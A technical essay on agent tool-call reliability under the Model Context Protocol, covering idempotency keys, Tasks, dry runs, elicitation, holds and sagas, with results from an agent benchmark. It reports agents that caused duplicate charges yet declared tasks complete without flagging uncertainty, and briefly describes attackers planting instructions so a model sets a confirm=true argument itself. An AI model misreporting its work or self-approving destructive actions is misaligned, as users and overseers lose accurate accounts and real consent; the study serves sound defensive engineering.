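The ID of an MCP request cannot serve as an idempotency key under the July 2026 revision, because every repeat gets a new ID. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, clients "MUST re-issue" a request lost to a broken stream "as a new request with a new request ID".

The rule can mean that a host must repeat every lost call, or only that any repeat must take this form. The second reading is more sensible, because the first would force a host to repeat a payment whose outcome it doesn't know. However, the changelog makes no exception for tools with side effects, and neither does *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the Model Context Protocol specification's page on how hosts and remote servers exchange messages.

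That page also requires the server to treat a closed stream, including one closed by a dropped connection, as a cancellation, and the server should then stop work as soon as practical. The server can't distinguish a user pressing "stop" from a wireless network failure. Stopping doesn't undo a completed charge, so the card may have been charged without the subscription being opened. The host can infer that the server should have stopped, but not how far it got.

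*Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) explains why the maintainers gave up reconnection. They wanted any machine to be able to handle any request, which is harder if a server has to remember each request after the connection fails in order to resume a stream. An idempotency key also requires the service to remember requests, but its owner can limit this to the few operations where a repeat does harm.

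The new revision also makes repeated calls part of normal operation. When a tool needs an answer from the user, the server returns the question, and the host resends the original call with the answer attached. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that the server's code determines whether the second call repeats the work. A tool that charges a card before asking its question could charge it again when the call is resent. The answer also changes the message, so a server that fingerprints the whole message would wrongly reject the second call as a different request. The fingerprint should cover only the tool's name and arguments.

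### Looking up the outcome with Tasks

Hefner and Roth require Tasks for work that has to survive a dropped connection. Tasks has been an official extension to MCP since the July revision. Each task is a record of a single tool call. The server returns a task ID instead of the result, and the host checks the status with `tasks/get` until the work ends. The status can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled.

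*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) requires the server to save the task before it sends the task ID, so that a lookup works as soon as the host receives the ID. The host should save the ID to permanent storage. If it then crashes, it can restart and look up the task to learn whether a charge went through, instead of repeating the call. It has to read the result as well as the status, because a task is still marked "completed" when the tool reports an error, such as a declined card.

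The server sets how long it keeps a task and may delete it afterwards, so a "not found" response doesn't prove that nothing happened. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server only has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task and may still finish the work. A host that tries to cancel a charge therefore has to keep checking the task's status to learn whether it stopped the charge in time.

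The extension leaves one gap. If the connection breaks before the task ID arrives, the host can't look up the task, even though the server may have created it and begun the work. An earlier version let hosts list their tasks, but Chang and McCaffrey removed this feature because many servers can't reliably match tasks to callers and might reveal one customer's tasks to another.

Bansal and Chang anticipated this problem in their 2025 proposal. They had the host create the task ID so that it could repeat a timed-out call and the server would recognise the ID and report a duplicate. They warned that if the server created the ID, the host would have "no safe way to retry". The adopted extension nevertheless has the server create the ID. The 2025 proposal also had a weakness, because it allowed servers to check for duplicate IDs but did not require them to.

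A provider can close the gap by combining idempotency keys with Tasks. If `create_invoice` requires a key and returns a task, the server can respond to a repeated call with the same key by returning the existing task's ID. The provider can't count on Tasks alone, because Model Context Protocol notes that support varies between hosts and a server may not return a task to a host that hasn't declared support. A read-only tool that looks up the outcome of an earlier call, such as `get_invoice_by_key`, is a simpler alternative that works with any host.

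### What agents do after an unknown outcome

Li, whose work Kovalenko and Redchych cite on repeated writes, tested how often agents cause duplicates in LIMBO, a test environment that simulates six services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents carried out tasks such as charging several customers for an invoice and notifying the finance team. LIMBO caused a fault, such as a timeout, at a chosen call and counted the effects in a ledger that the agents couldn't see. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, and each instruction told the agent to do everything exactly once.

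In the basic version, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. The duplicate rates below come from runs in a simple harness without added safeguards:

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the response was lost | A timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an internal error | An error | 8% | 47% |
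| It was still under way and took effect 90 seconds after sending | A timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li left it out of the combined figures.

The frontier models handled lost responses well because they usually checked before repeating a write. Mere reluctance to act does not explain this, because when the write had never taken effect, agents still completed the task in 99% of runs and created duplicates in only 0.6%.

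When the write was still in progress, the same check found nothing, so the agent repeated a request that was about to succeed. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the write still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a search with a documented delay in showing new records. They waited out that delay but counted it from the error, when the original write had not happened yet.

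The 74% for double delivery depends on the mix of services tested and shows little about the models. The agent receives a success response and has no reason to act differently, so the result depends on whether the write was naturally idempotent or carried a key from the start. About three quarters of the tested writes had neither protection.

Agents rarely noticed their duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. A user who reads only the final report would not know that a customer had paid twice.

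Two smaller tests bear on what providers should declare. When Li removed all statements about delays and consistency from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning to each write that it was not idempotent didn't reduce duplicates. The rate was 24% with the warning and 22% without. The warning was apparently redundant because the models could already predict that repeating an email call would send a second email. It seems more useful for providers to state how long to wait after a write before relying on search results.

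Models can duplicate more writes when they have a way to check whether a write succeeded. Across the faults that followed a successful or delayed write, frontier models duplicated 28% of the non-idempotent writes they could look up immediately, but 13% of those they couldn't look up at all. When they couldn't look up a write, they mostly asked a human operator. The simulated operator, when available, always told the truth and knew about writes still under way. Real support staff often wouldn't know about those writes.

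### What keys changed

Li then let every non-idempotent write accept a key and updated the descriptions to explain it, but changed nothing else. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for writes still under way, and from 74% to 7% for double delivery.

The harness made little difference. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in the simple harness and in three commercial or open-source ones, including Codex CLI and Copilot CLI. Across the four harnesses, it created duplicates in 35% to 37% of runs with the relevant faults when most services did not accept idempotency keys, and in none when every write accepted one.

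Many software libraries automatically repeat a failed request up to three times without telling the program that uses them. When Li added this behaviour to the basic version, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The retries hid the first failure from the model, so it could not check whether the request had already taken effect.

Li planned the main comparison of models and faults, and the test of automatic retries, before running the study. The tests with keys on every write and the waiting tests described below were exploratory. They are still persuasive, because each compared the same tasks and faults, and the effect of keys is large. However, the services were simulated, and the twelve task types don't cover everything agents do. In another exploratory test, removing the instruction to act exactly once raised duplicates from 58% to 71% for writes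 still under way.

### Why checking first is not enough

Li proves that better models can't fully solve the problem of delayed writes. When a payment times out, for example, the network may have lost the request, or the request may just be slow and arrive 90 seconds after the timeout.

| Time after the timeout | The request was lost | The request is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sees a timeout | The agent sees a timeout |
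| 20 s | It checks and finds no charge | It checks and finds no charge |
| 25 s | It repeats the payment: one charge | It repeats the payment: one charge |
| 90 s | Nothing happens | The original arrives: two charges |

Up to the 25-second mark, the agent sees the same things in both columns, so it can't tell which situation it is in. Any rule that makes it repeat the payment in the first column will also make it repeat the payment in the second, creating a duplicate. Never repeating the payment would avoid the duplicate, but then the customer in the first column would never pay.

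If the agent waits ten minutes instead, it will handle the 90-second delay correctly but will create a duplicate if the original request arrives after eleven minutes. In general, let *T* be the longest time the agent needs to finish the task when the request is lost, and λ the delay before a new charge shows up in a check. Li's first proposition is that the agent will always create a duplicate if the original request arrives later than *T* + λ. This applies to any agent that relies on checks alone and any write that is neither idempotent nor protected by a key, however capable the model is.

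The second proposition is that keys solve the problem. Suppose the service acts at most once on each key and returns the original result for repeats, and the agent resends the request with the same key until it gets an answer. The card is then charged exactly once, because the service won't act on a second copy and the agent doesn't stop until the service confirms the charge. In the table's second column, the service would charge the card at 25 seconds and record the key. When the original request arrived at 90 seconds, the service would find the key and not charge the card again. For a batch of several writes, a repeat must also resume where the first attempt stopped.

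The proof assumes that the service still has the key when the slow request arrives, so the service must keep each key for longer than the longest delay. This means storing a small record for longer. An agent without a key also has to allow for the delay, but it has to do so by making the user wait.

### What waiting costs

If a service guarantees that every request finishes or fails within a certain time, an agent without keys can wait that long, plus any delay in the search, and then check whether the request took effect. Li tested this with a program that held back repeats for a set time and checked before letting them through. Every slow write took effect 90 seconds after sending in one set of runs, and between 40 seconds and two hours after sending in the other.

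| Policy | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Average time | Exactly once, varying delay | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | – | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write, agent decides | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |

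When delays had a short, known limit, waiting two minutes worked even better than using keys, because agents sometimes misused the keys. When delays varied, even an hour's wait was not enough, since 18% of the slow writes took longer. Keys gave better results in under a minute.

A service owner that can't offer keys yet can at least publish such a limit. It can also create one by letting callers put a deadline in the request and refusing to start work after that deadline. The agent then needs to wait only until the deadline, plus the longest time the work can take. Few web services document a limit, according to Li, and none of the simulated ones did.

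### Who should create the key

When the model is responsible for the key, it can cause duplicates by omitting or changing it, as the remaining duplicates in LIMBO show. In the tests with keys available for every write, agents repeated a slow write with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. Adding a key to the repeat can't prevent this, because the original request has already been sent without one. In two more cases the agent changed the key when repeating the write, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both caused duplicates.

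Models also tend to choose meaningful keys. One agent in LIMBO used the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon" when announcing a software release on the social network Mastodon. Such a key is useful because a model that has lost track of its earlier steps may be able to reconstruct it. But the key is also easy to guess, and if the user later wants to announce the same release again, the model may reuse the key and publish nothing.

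The tool provider's server receives a call only after the host has sent it. An idempotency key created by the server therefore covers the server's own requests to the service, but it can't identify two calls from the host as the same operation.

The harness is better placed to supply the key because it can create a random one before the first attempt, save it to disk and attach it to every retry, including those that a software library sends automatically. Li proposes that the harness fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any different key the model supplies on a retry.

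It is hard to tell whether a repeated call is a retry or a new action. If a user orders two identical €50 gift cards, the model correctly makes the same call twice, but a harness that derived the key from the arguments would merge the orders. A workable rule is to reuse a key only while the outcome of an earlier identical call is unknown, and to create a new one once the service has confirmed that call. This rule still fails if the order for the first card times out and the model moves on to the second, so the harness should then find out what happened to the first order before sending another.

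Telling the model about a safeguard can also lead to more duplicates. Li tested a safeguard that announced it would check before any identical repeat. When a write was slow, GPT-6 Sol asked a human in 3% of runs with this safeguard, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model relied on a check that couldn't detect a write still in progress. The harness can avoid this by attaching the key without telling the model.

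For payments and other calls that do harm if repeated, it is best for the harness to create and keep the key, the tool provider to pass it on unchanged or derive further keys from it, and the service owner to enforce it. MCP doesn't yet give the harness a standard place to put the key. Until it does, a provider can make the key a required input and explain in its description that the model must choose it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry.

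## Dry runs, previews and confirmation by the server

A provider can offer a dry run, a request that reports what an operation would do without doing it. A dry run can catch an unwanted charge before it is made, whereas an idempotency key only prevents the same charge from being made twice. Providers use the term "dry run" for both shallow and thorough checks, so an agent may trust a shallow one too much.

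### Four designs that check different things

Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual machines, checks the least in a dry run. If a caller adds the `DryRun` parameter to a request, EC2 tests whether the caller has permission to make it. EC2 returns an error either way, `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. A harness that treats every error as a failure will record a successful dry run as a failure.

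AIP-163, one of Google's design guidelines for web services, describes a field called `validate_only`. When a request sets this field, the service runs the same permission checks and validation as for a real request, and reports an error if it finds that the real request would fail. Otherwise, it returns the response that the real request would produce, leaving out values that aren't available yet, such as the number of an invoice it hasn't created.

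In a server-side dry run, Kubernetes runs nearly the whole request. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* explains that the API server, which receives changes to the system, fills in default values, applies policies and validates the result, but does not store it.

Terraform, a program for setting up cloud infrastructure, compares what exists with a description of what the user wants, and produces a plan listing what it would create, change and destroy. The user can save this plan to a file and apply it later. Terraform then carries out the saved actions instead of working out new ones. It doesn't ask for confirmation at that point, because supplying the saved plan counts as approval.

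| Design | What it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 `DryRun` | The caller's permission | Amazon has no machine of the requested type available |
| `validate_only` | Permission and the content of the request | The data changes before the real request |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | Everything up to saving | Kubernetes saves the change, but no machine has room to run the program |
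| Terraform saved plan | The difference between the current and the desired infrastructure | The cloud provider refuses one of the planned changes |

An MCP provider could add a `dry_run` input to `delete_invoice`, but the tool's hints would still have to cover the real deletion. Many hosts would interrupt the user even for a harmless preview. The provider can truthfully mark a separate tool, such as `preview_deletion`, as read-only.

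### Kubernetes: a declaration with consequences

A Kubernetes dry run can call programs that the Kubernetes developers didn't write. An organisation can add admission webhooks, programs that the API server contacts before it saves a change. These webhooks can approve, reject or modify the change, and some also change other systems. Suppose a webhook reserves a network address in a company's register whenever someone creates a service. If it did this during a dry run, the register would contain an address for a service that doesn't exist.

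Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* therefore requires the webhook's configuration to state its side effects, with one of two values:

- `None`: calling the webhook has no side effects.
- `NoneOnDryRun`: the webhook may have side effects, but suppresses them when a request is marked as a dry run.

If a webhook has not declared that it is safe in a dry run, the API server doesn't contact it, and the dry-run request fails. If the server skipped the webhook and continued, the preview would leave out a check that the real request has to pass.

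According to Materialize's code documentation, an older version of the interface also accepted `Some` and `Unknown`, and dry runs that matched a webhook with either value failed automatically. The current version accepts neither, so anyone registering a new webhook through it must promise that dry runs are safe. *KEP-576*, Kubernetes' design document for dry runs, lists several built-in controllers that might also have side effects, including the one that enforces resource quotas.

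The rule can break things that used to work. Koski's 2020 bug report, *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support*, describes how a webhook created by the deployment tool Juju kept the networking software Istio from finishing its setup. Koski suspected dry-run support would solve the problem, and Juju's developers later released a fix.

Kubernetes still relies on the webhook's author to declare side effects accurately, as a host does with an MCP hint. A webhook that declares `None` but writes to a register will also write to it during a dry run, and an author might choose `None` without checking, just to make an error go away. But if the declaration is missing, Kubernetes stops the dry run before the webhook can cause side effects, and the author learns of the omission from the first failed request. Leaving out an MCP hint has no such effect for the provider unless the host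 applies the cautious defaults.

### How a preview can go wrong

A dry run can make real changes if the server passes the request to a program that doesn't support dry runs. Suppose the volunteer's server accepts `dry_run` and passes it to the invoicing company's API, which has no such option. If the API ignores fields it doesn't recognise, as many web services do, it will delete the invoice. The volunteer should instead build the preview from calls that only read data, for example by looking up the invoice and returning its details.

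The same thing can happen when a developer follows the current documentation and sends `dry_run=true` to a server that still runs last year's version. Kubernetes' command-line program, kubectl, has included a check that the API server supports dry runs before sending one, because an older server would have saved the change.

A provider can avoid the danger by giving the preview its own name. An old server that receives a call to `preview_deletion` returns an error because it has no such tool. The provider can also make previewing the default, so that the tool deletes only when the caller supplies proof of an earlier preview. A caller that forgets this argument only has to make one extra call, whereas forgetting `dry_run=true` on a tool that deletes by default destroys data.

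None of this helps if the data changes after an accurate preview. Terraform partly guards against this by refusing to apply a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. However, a change made directly in the cloud provider's console doesn't alter that record, so the check doesn't detect it.

### Forty invoices become forty-three

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete all void invoices. At 10:00 the agent requests a preview, which lists 40. At 10:04 a colleague voids three more and adds a note to one of the original 40, asking everyone to keep it for the tax audit. At 10:06 the user approves the deletion, and 43 invoices now match.

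| What the agent sends | What the service does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same search again | Deletes 43 | Nobody reviewed three of them |
| The search and an expected count of 40 | Refuses | Would miss one invoice replacing another |
| The 40 invoice numbers | Deletes 40 | Deletes the invoice needed for the audit |
| The version of the whole invoice list | Refuses | Any unrelated edit also blocks the deletion |
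| A token for the 40 invoices and their versions | Deletes 39 and reports the one that changed | The service has to store or sign the plan |

HTTP has a standard way to send a version. The service returns an identifier called an ETag with the data, and the caller sends it back in an `If-Match` header. If the data has changed, the service rejects the request with status 412. This works well for one invoice, but for a whole list it depends on how often the list changes. If edits arrive at random, about two an hour, there is an 18% chance of one during a six-minute wait for approval. If the user answers the next morning, the agent will almost certainly have to start again.

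The token is the best choice for a large deletion. The preview could return this:

```json
{
  "plan_id": "pl_7Qx2m9",
  "action": "delete",
  "count": 40,
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z"
}
```

The agent then calls `apply_deletion` with the plan's identifier and no search terms, so it can't accidentally widen the deletion. The service compares each invoice's version with the one in the plan and, if they match, deletes the invoice in the same transaction. If it checked all 40 first and deleted them afterwards, an invoice could change between the check and the deletion. The provider also has to decide whether one changed invoice should stop the other 39 deletions. Continuing is reasonable when the records are independent, but not when they belong together, such as the two halves of a transfer.

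No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether previews reduce agents' errors, and they may not. In Li's tests, one model created more duplicates after learning that a safeguard would check its repeated writes, and seeing a preview might also make a model act more boldly. The version check is useful either way, because the service enforces it whether or not the model understood what it read.

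### How an MCP server asks first

With elicitation, the server can show the user the preview. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement that its tools would be able to confirm a new project's cost, or a query that deletes data, before acting.

In older versions of the protocol, the server sent its question while the original call was still open and waited for the answer. This is awkward for a service that runs on several machines. Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026), in *SEP-2322*, point out that the answer could reach a different machine from the one that was waiting, and that a user might take days to reply or never do so. They proposed the pattern that replaced it in the July 2026 revision, multi-round-trip requests:

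1. The host calls `delete_invoices`.
2. The server finds 40 matches and returns the status `input_required`, a question for the user and, if it needs one, a piece of text called `requestState`. This ends the first request.
3. The host shows the question to the user.
4. The host sends the original call again with a new request ID, the answer and an unchanged copy of `requestState`.
5. The server checks the answer, deletes the invoices and returns the result.

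`requestState` works like a bookmark. It lets any of the provider's machines continue from where the first one stopped, without a shared database.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the host to show which server sent the request and to offer clear ways to decline or cancel. The user's response is "accept", "decline" or "cancel", where "cancel" means that they closed the dialog without choosing. "Accept" only means that the user submitted the form. If the form has a box labelled "Delete these invoices" and the user submits it unticked, the server receives "accept" even though the user hasn't agreed to the deletion. The server therefore has to check both the response and the box.

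A server can also cause problems by treating a refusal as a missing answer. A sample deployment tool on Model Context Protocol's *input_required* page does this, asking again unless the answer is yes. The next example on that page correctly cancels the operation after a refusal.

### What must not have happened before the question

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) doesn't explicitly forbid a server from making changes before it asks for confirmation, but it tells servers not to assume that the host will ever answer or repeat the call. If a server deletes ten of 40 invoices before asking about the rest, and the user then closes the laptop, the server will have deleted those ten without anyone's approval.

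Changes that a tool makes before asking for confirmation can also happen twice. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the tool's code runs again from the start when the host repeats the call. The simplified code in the proposal by Roth and colleagues does some work before it checks whether it needs to ask. Repeating that work is harmless if it is a search, but a payment would be made twice.

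Until the user answers, a server should therefore only read data or make provisional changes that expire automatically. If it has to do a lot of work first, such as starting a virtual machine, Roth and colleagues recommend using a task, which saves its progress on the server and continues after the answer instead of starting again.

### Tying the answer to the question

Because `requestState` passes through the host, a malicious host could change it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a `requestState` that records the current step and three files to delete. An attacker advances the step and substitutes a different file, and the server treats that file as one the user has already agreed to delete.

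The specification requires the server to protect the text against tampering whenever changing it could affect permissions or the tool's actions. It also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call. In the official Python software kit, the standard server encrypts the text by default and accepts it for 600 seconds, while the official TypeScript kit applies no protection until the developer turns it on.

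*Multi-round-trip requests*, from the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Python kit, describes a feature that helps with stale previews. When a tool uses the kit's built-in way of asking, the kit ties each answer to the exact wording of the question. If the user agreed to "Delete 40 void invoices?" and the server would now ask about 43, the old answer no longer counts and the server asks again. If the number kept changing, the server would keep asking until the host reached its limit, ten rounds by default, and gave up. If one invoice replaced another, the wording would stay the same and the old answer would still count. A developer can avoid both problems by building the question by hand and putting the 40 invoice numbers and their versions in `requestState`, as with the token.

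The server can also leave important details out of the text it signs. In *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, Caldeira (2026) presents a demonstration in which a person approves a script that deletes old user records from a database. The server signs the name of the database, the name of the script and the time, and rejects the approval after five minutes. But it doesn't sign the script's contents. If someone edited the script during those five minutes, the approval would still be valid, even though the person who gave it hadn't read the new version.

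A server can also receive the same approval twice. Expiry and signatures don't prevent this, so the specification requires the server to keep its own record of used approvals if an approval must work only once. For `email_invoice`, the record should include the result, as with an idempotency key, so that the server can return that result if the approved call is repeated instead of sending a second email.

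### Why `confirm=true` is not human approval

Some providers require the caller to set an argument such as `confirm=true` before a destructive action. The model writes the tool's arguments, so it can set this one without asking anyone, as the models in Yao and colleagues' trials did. An attacker can also plant an instruction telling the model to set it. The server receives the same message whether the user agreed, the model guessed or an attacker planted the instruction.

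A confirmation argument can help if a call without it returns a preview, because the preview gives the model a chance to notice a mistake. But the model is checking its own work, so the provider should not describe this check as the user's consent.

Model Context Protocol's *Dependencies* shows how the Python SDK lets a server get confirmation from the user without letting the model answer instead. A developer can mark a parameter so that the server fills it in by asking the user. The model doesn't see this parameter among the tool's inputs, and the server ignores any value that a caller sends for it. By default, the tool's code doesn't run if the user declines.

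Even then, the server can't be sure that a person answered, because the answer comes from the host. The sample client in the Python documentation accepts a question automatically. django-stateless-mcp's *Recipe* (2026), a guide for a web framework, notes that users of Claude Code can also choose to set up automatic answers, in which case the server gets an answer even though the user hasn't looked at the 40 invoices.

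For a large payment, the server can ask the user to open a web page on the provider's own site and confirm there. The host must not open the page without the user's consent, and the host's "accept" response means only that the user agreed to open it. The server receives the actual decision through its own page, where it can require the user to log in. A confirmation on that page is stronger evidence of the user's approval than a form that the host fills in, although an agent that controls the user's browser might still be able to click the button.

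Some hosts can't relay questions. When django-stateless-mcp's developers checked on 10 August 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code supported elicitation, but the Claude website did not, and they found no documented support in ChatGPT. Where elicitation is unavailable, they say a tool that would ask for a missing email address can take it as an ordinary argument, but a tool that needs approval for a deletion should refuse to delete.

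### Checking the effect of one call in advance

A server that asks users to confirm every call to a versatile tool would soon annoy them. *SEP-1862*, by Sam Morrow (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), proposes a way for the host to find out beforehand whether a particular call is risky.

The proposal's example is `manage_files`, a tool that can read or delete files, so its fixed hints have to mark it as destructive. Before calling it, the host would send the tool's name and the intended arguments to a new method, `tools/resolve`. The server would return the tool's definition with hints for that call alone. For a request to read a file, it would set `readOnlyHint` to true, and the host could skip the confirmation prompt. A host that doesn't use the method relies on the fixed hints, which describe the worst case.

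Morrow first suggested returning only the hints, but switched to returning the whole definition after another developer warned that hosts might have to make several separate checks before each call. The whole definition can also include other details, such as the cost of a call or the permissions it needs. A reviewer, connor4312, supported the idea but pointed out that the new definition might list different inputs, which could make the arguments the host had just sent invalid. SEP-1862 is still a draft.

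The method would suit `run_query`, whose effect depends entirely on the command, if the server can reliably determine what a command does. But the answer would still be a hint, and a dishonest server could label a deletion read-only. The answer could also go out of date, like any other preview. For example, writing to a file that doesn't exist yet only adds a file, but if another program creates that file before the real call arrives, the same arguments will overwrite it.

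## Endpoints that hold, commit or undo changes

A dry run changes nothing, so the agent still has to make the real request, and conditions may have changed by then. Some services let a change exist before it is final. A hotel might set a room aside for twenty minutes, or an invoicing company might keep deleted invoices for a month. These designs differ most in what remains if the caller sends no further requests, for instance because its host crashes.

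### Deletion with a recovery period

The invoicing company's 30-day recycle bin helps an agent only if the provider also offers a `restore_invoice` tool and the invoice's identifier still works after deletion. The response to `delete_invoice` should include the deadline for restoring the invoice.

If the agent takes no further action after the deletion, the invoice stays in the bin for 30 days and then disappears permanently, so somebody has to notice a mistake before then. The company pays for the storage in the meantime. Some users want data gone immediately, so the company also needs a way to erase an invoice permanently without the wait. A separate `purge_invoice` tool is best for this, because repeating `delete_invoice` then leaves the invoice in the bin, and the provider can truthfully mark `delete_invoice` as idempotent.

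Restoring an invoice fully reverses the deletion only if its number, payments and notes come back with it. The company should therefore not give the number to a new invoice during the 30 days.

### Compensating actions and sagas

A database transaction that runs for a long time ties up data that shorter ones need. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other users' transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensating transactions amend the part that was completed.

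A saga might book a flight, a hotel and then a car for a trip. If no car is available, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. While the saga runs, other people can see the bookings and act on them.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, says that compensation doesn't necessarily restore the original state and that its logic depends on the application. The guide recommends making each compensating step idempotent, because compensation can fail partway through and need repeating. Compensation also isn't always the right response to a failure. Microsoft's *compensating transaction*, a newer version of the guide, gives the example of a customer who has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel, where offering a room at another hotel is better than cancelling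 the flights.

In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the database system makes sure compensation happens. An agent's tools often belong to different companies, and the airline doesn't know that its flight is part of a trip with a hotel. If the agent stops responding, both bookings stand until someone cancels them. To recover automatically, the harness needs a log that survives a crash and a program that reads the log and cancels the bookings.

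Undoing a step is harder when several agents work at once. If one agent adds €100 of credit to a customer's account and a second agent spends it, the first can no longer undo its step without affecting the second agent's purchase. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists the need for coordination between agents among the open problems of compensation.

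A cancellation is itself an action, so it needs permission. Under the Five-Plane design, a policy that permits an action under some condition also permits its compensation if the condition stops being true. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes an experimental system for running agents, instead treats any compensation as an operation that needs its own authorisation. Automatic permission lets a program clean up while the user is asleep, while separate authorisation makes it harder for an agent to mistakenly cancel a booking the user wants to keep.

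### Holds that expire

A hold is a provisional change that lapses by itself unless someone confirms it in time. The usual pattern has three operations, try, confirm and cancel. An agent might call `hold_room` and receive this:

```json
{
  "hold_id": "h_52c1",
  "price_cents": 70000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T10:20:00Z",
  "on_expiry": "release"
}
```

It then calls `confirm_hold` or `cancel_hold` with the hold's ID. If it does neither, the hotel releases the room at 10:20.

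Card payments can work in a similar way. When a merchant requests an authorisation, the customer's bank sets the money aside. The merchant later captures the payment, which takes the money, or cancels the authorisation. In the subscription example, the agent could authorise €50, open the subscription and then have the payment captured. If the agent stopped after the authorisation, the customer would not have paid for a subscription they never received, but could not spend that €50 until the authorisation lapsed.

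Holds also make unknown outcomes less harmful. If the response to `hold_room` gets lost, the agent can call it again. At worst, the hotel holds two rooms until the spare hold expires. Repeating `confirm_hold` is safe if the service confirms each hold at most once, because the hold's ID then works like an idempotency key.

Restate, a company that makes software for running multi-step tasks, advises developers to register the cancellation once a reservation has succeeded and they have its ID. A crash between the reservation and the registration would leave the harness without a way to cancel, but Restate notes that services of this kind usually cancel unconfirmed reservations after a timeout.

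An agent with several holds has to confirm them all before the earliest one expires. If it crashes between two confirmations, one purchase is final and the other hold lapses. It should therefore first confirm the bookings it can still cancel afterward, and confirm the non-refundable ones last.

Holds cost the service owner sales. If a hotel receives 30 hold requests an hour and each hold lasts the full 20 minutes, an average of 30 × ⅓ = 10 rooms are off sale at any time. An agent that compares prices by holding rooms at twenty hotels, then books only one, keeps rooms off sale at the other nineteen without buying anything from them. Owners can limit the number of holds per customer or charge a deposit.

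### Batches, and prepare and commit

A service can also accept several changes in one request and apply either all or none of them. The owner can do this with a single database transaction, so a caller that stops responding never leaves a batch half applied. The caller may still not know whether the batch took effect, so the request also needs an idempotency key. The provider should say what it means by "batch", because some services process the items one by one and can return a mix of successes and failures.

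An ordinary batch covers only one owner's system. To get the same result across several companies, the companies have to take part in a protocol known as two-phase commit:

1. A coordinator asks each service to prepare its change.
2. Each service checks that it can make the change, reserves what it needs, saves a promise to go ahead if asked, and answers yes or no.
3. If every service says yes, the coordinator saves the decision to commit. Otherwise it decides to abort.
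4. The coordinator tells all the services, which carry out the decision.

The weak point is a coordinator crash after a service has reported that it can commit. The service can't safely cancel, because the coordinator may already have sent another service the instruction to commit. It can't safely commit either, because another service may have reported that it can't. It has to keep the seat or room reserved until it receives the decision.

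If the coordinator ran on a user's laptop, an airline might have to keep a seat empty until the user opened the laptop again. Few companies would let a stranger do this. A hold expires, which limits how long the company has to wait, but the agent can then no longer be certain that both purchases will go through.

| Design | What remains if the caller goes silent | For how long | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
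| Recoverable deletion | A deleted record that someone can restore | Until the recovery period ends and the loss becomes permanent | The service owner, for storage |
| Saga | Every completed step | Until someone runs the compensating actions | The customer, for unwanted purchases and cancellation fees |
| Hold | A provisional change | Until it expires | The service owner, in lost sales, or the customer whose money the bank has set aside |
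| All-or-nothing batch | All of the changes or none | Permanently | The service owner, whose other requests may briefly have to wait |
| Prepare and commit | Prepared changes at every service, if no decision has reached them | Until the coordinator recovers | Every participating service and its other customers |

### The €1,500 trip under each design

The table applies each design to the prices from Trofimov and Novikov's over-budget trip, a €900 flight and a €700 hotel. With direct purchase, the flight is non-refundable. The last column assumes that the agent sends nothing more after its first requests succeed.

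| Design | What happens | Cost of giving up the trip | If the agent goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | The agent buys both, finds that they cost €1,600 and cancels the hotel | €900 | The user has bought both |
| Quotes | The agent sees the total of €1,600 and buys nothing | €0 | Nothing remains |
| Free cancellation for a day | The agent buys both and cancels them in time | €0 | Both purchases become final after a day |
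| Saga, assuming a €100 fee for cancelling the flight | The agent buys both and cancels both | €100 | The user has bought both |
| Holds | The agent holds both and sees the total | €0 | Both holds lapse |
| Batch with a €1,500 limit | A travel company that sells both refuses the order | €0 | Nothing remains |
| Prepare and commit | Both companies prepare, and the agent aborts | €0 | The seat and room stay reserved until the agent recovers |

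The batch needs the spending limit. "All or nothing" only prevents the travel company from booking half a trip, so without the limit it would book both parts and the user would be €100 over budget. Quotes are easy to get, but a price can rise before the purchase unless the seller guarantees it.

Holds are the most useful here because the agent doesn't have to start again. It can give up the hotel, keep the flight on hold, and look for a room that costs up to €600.

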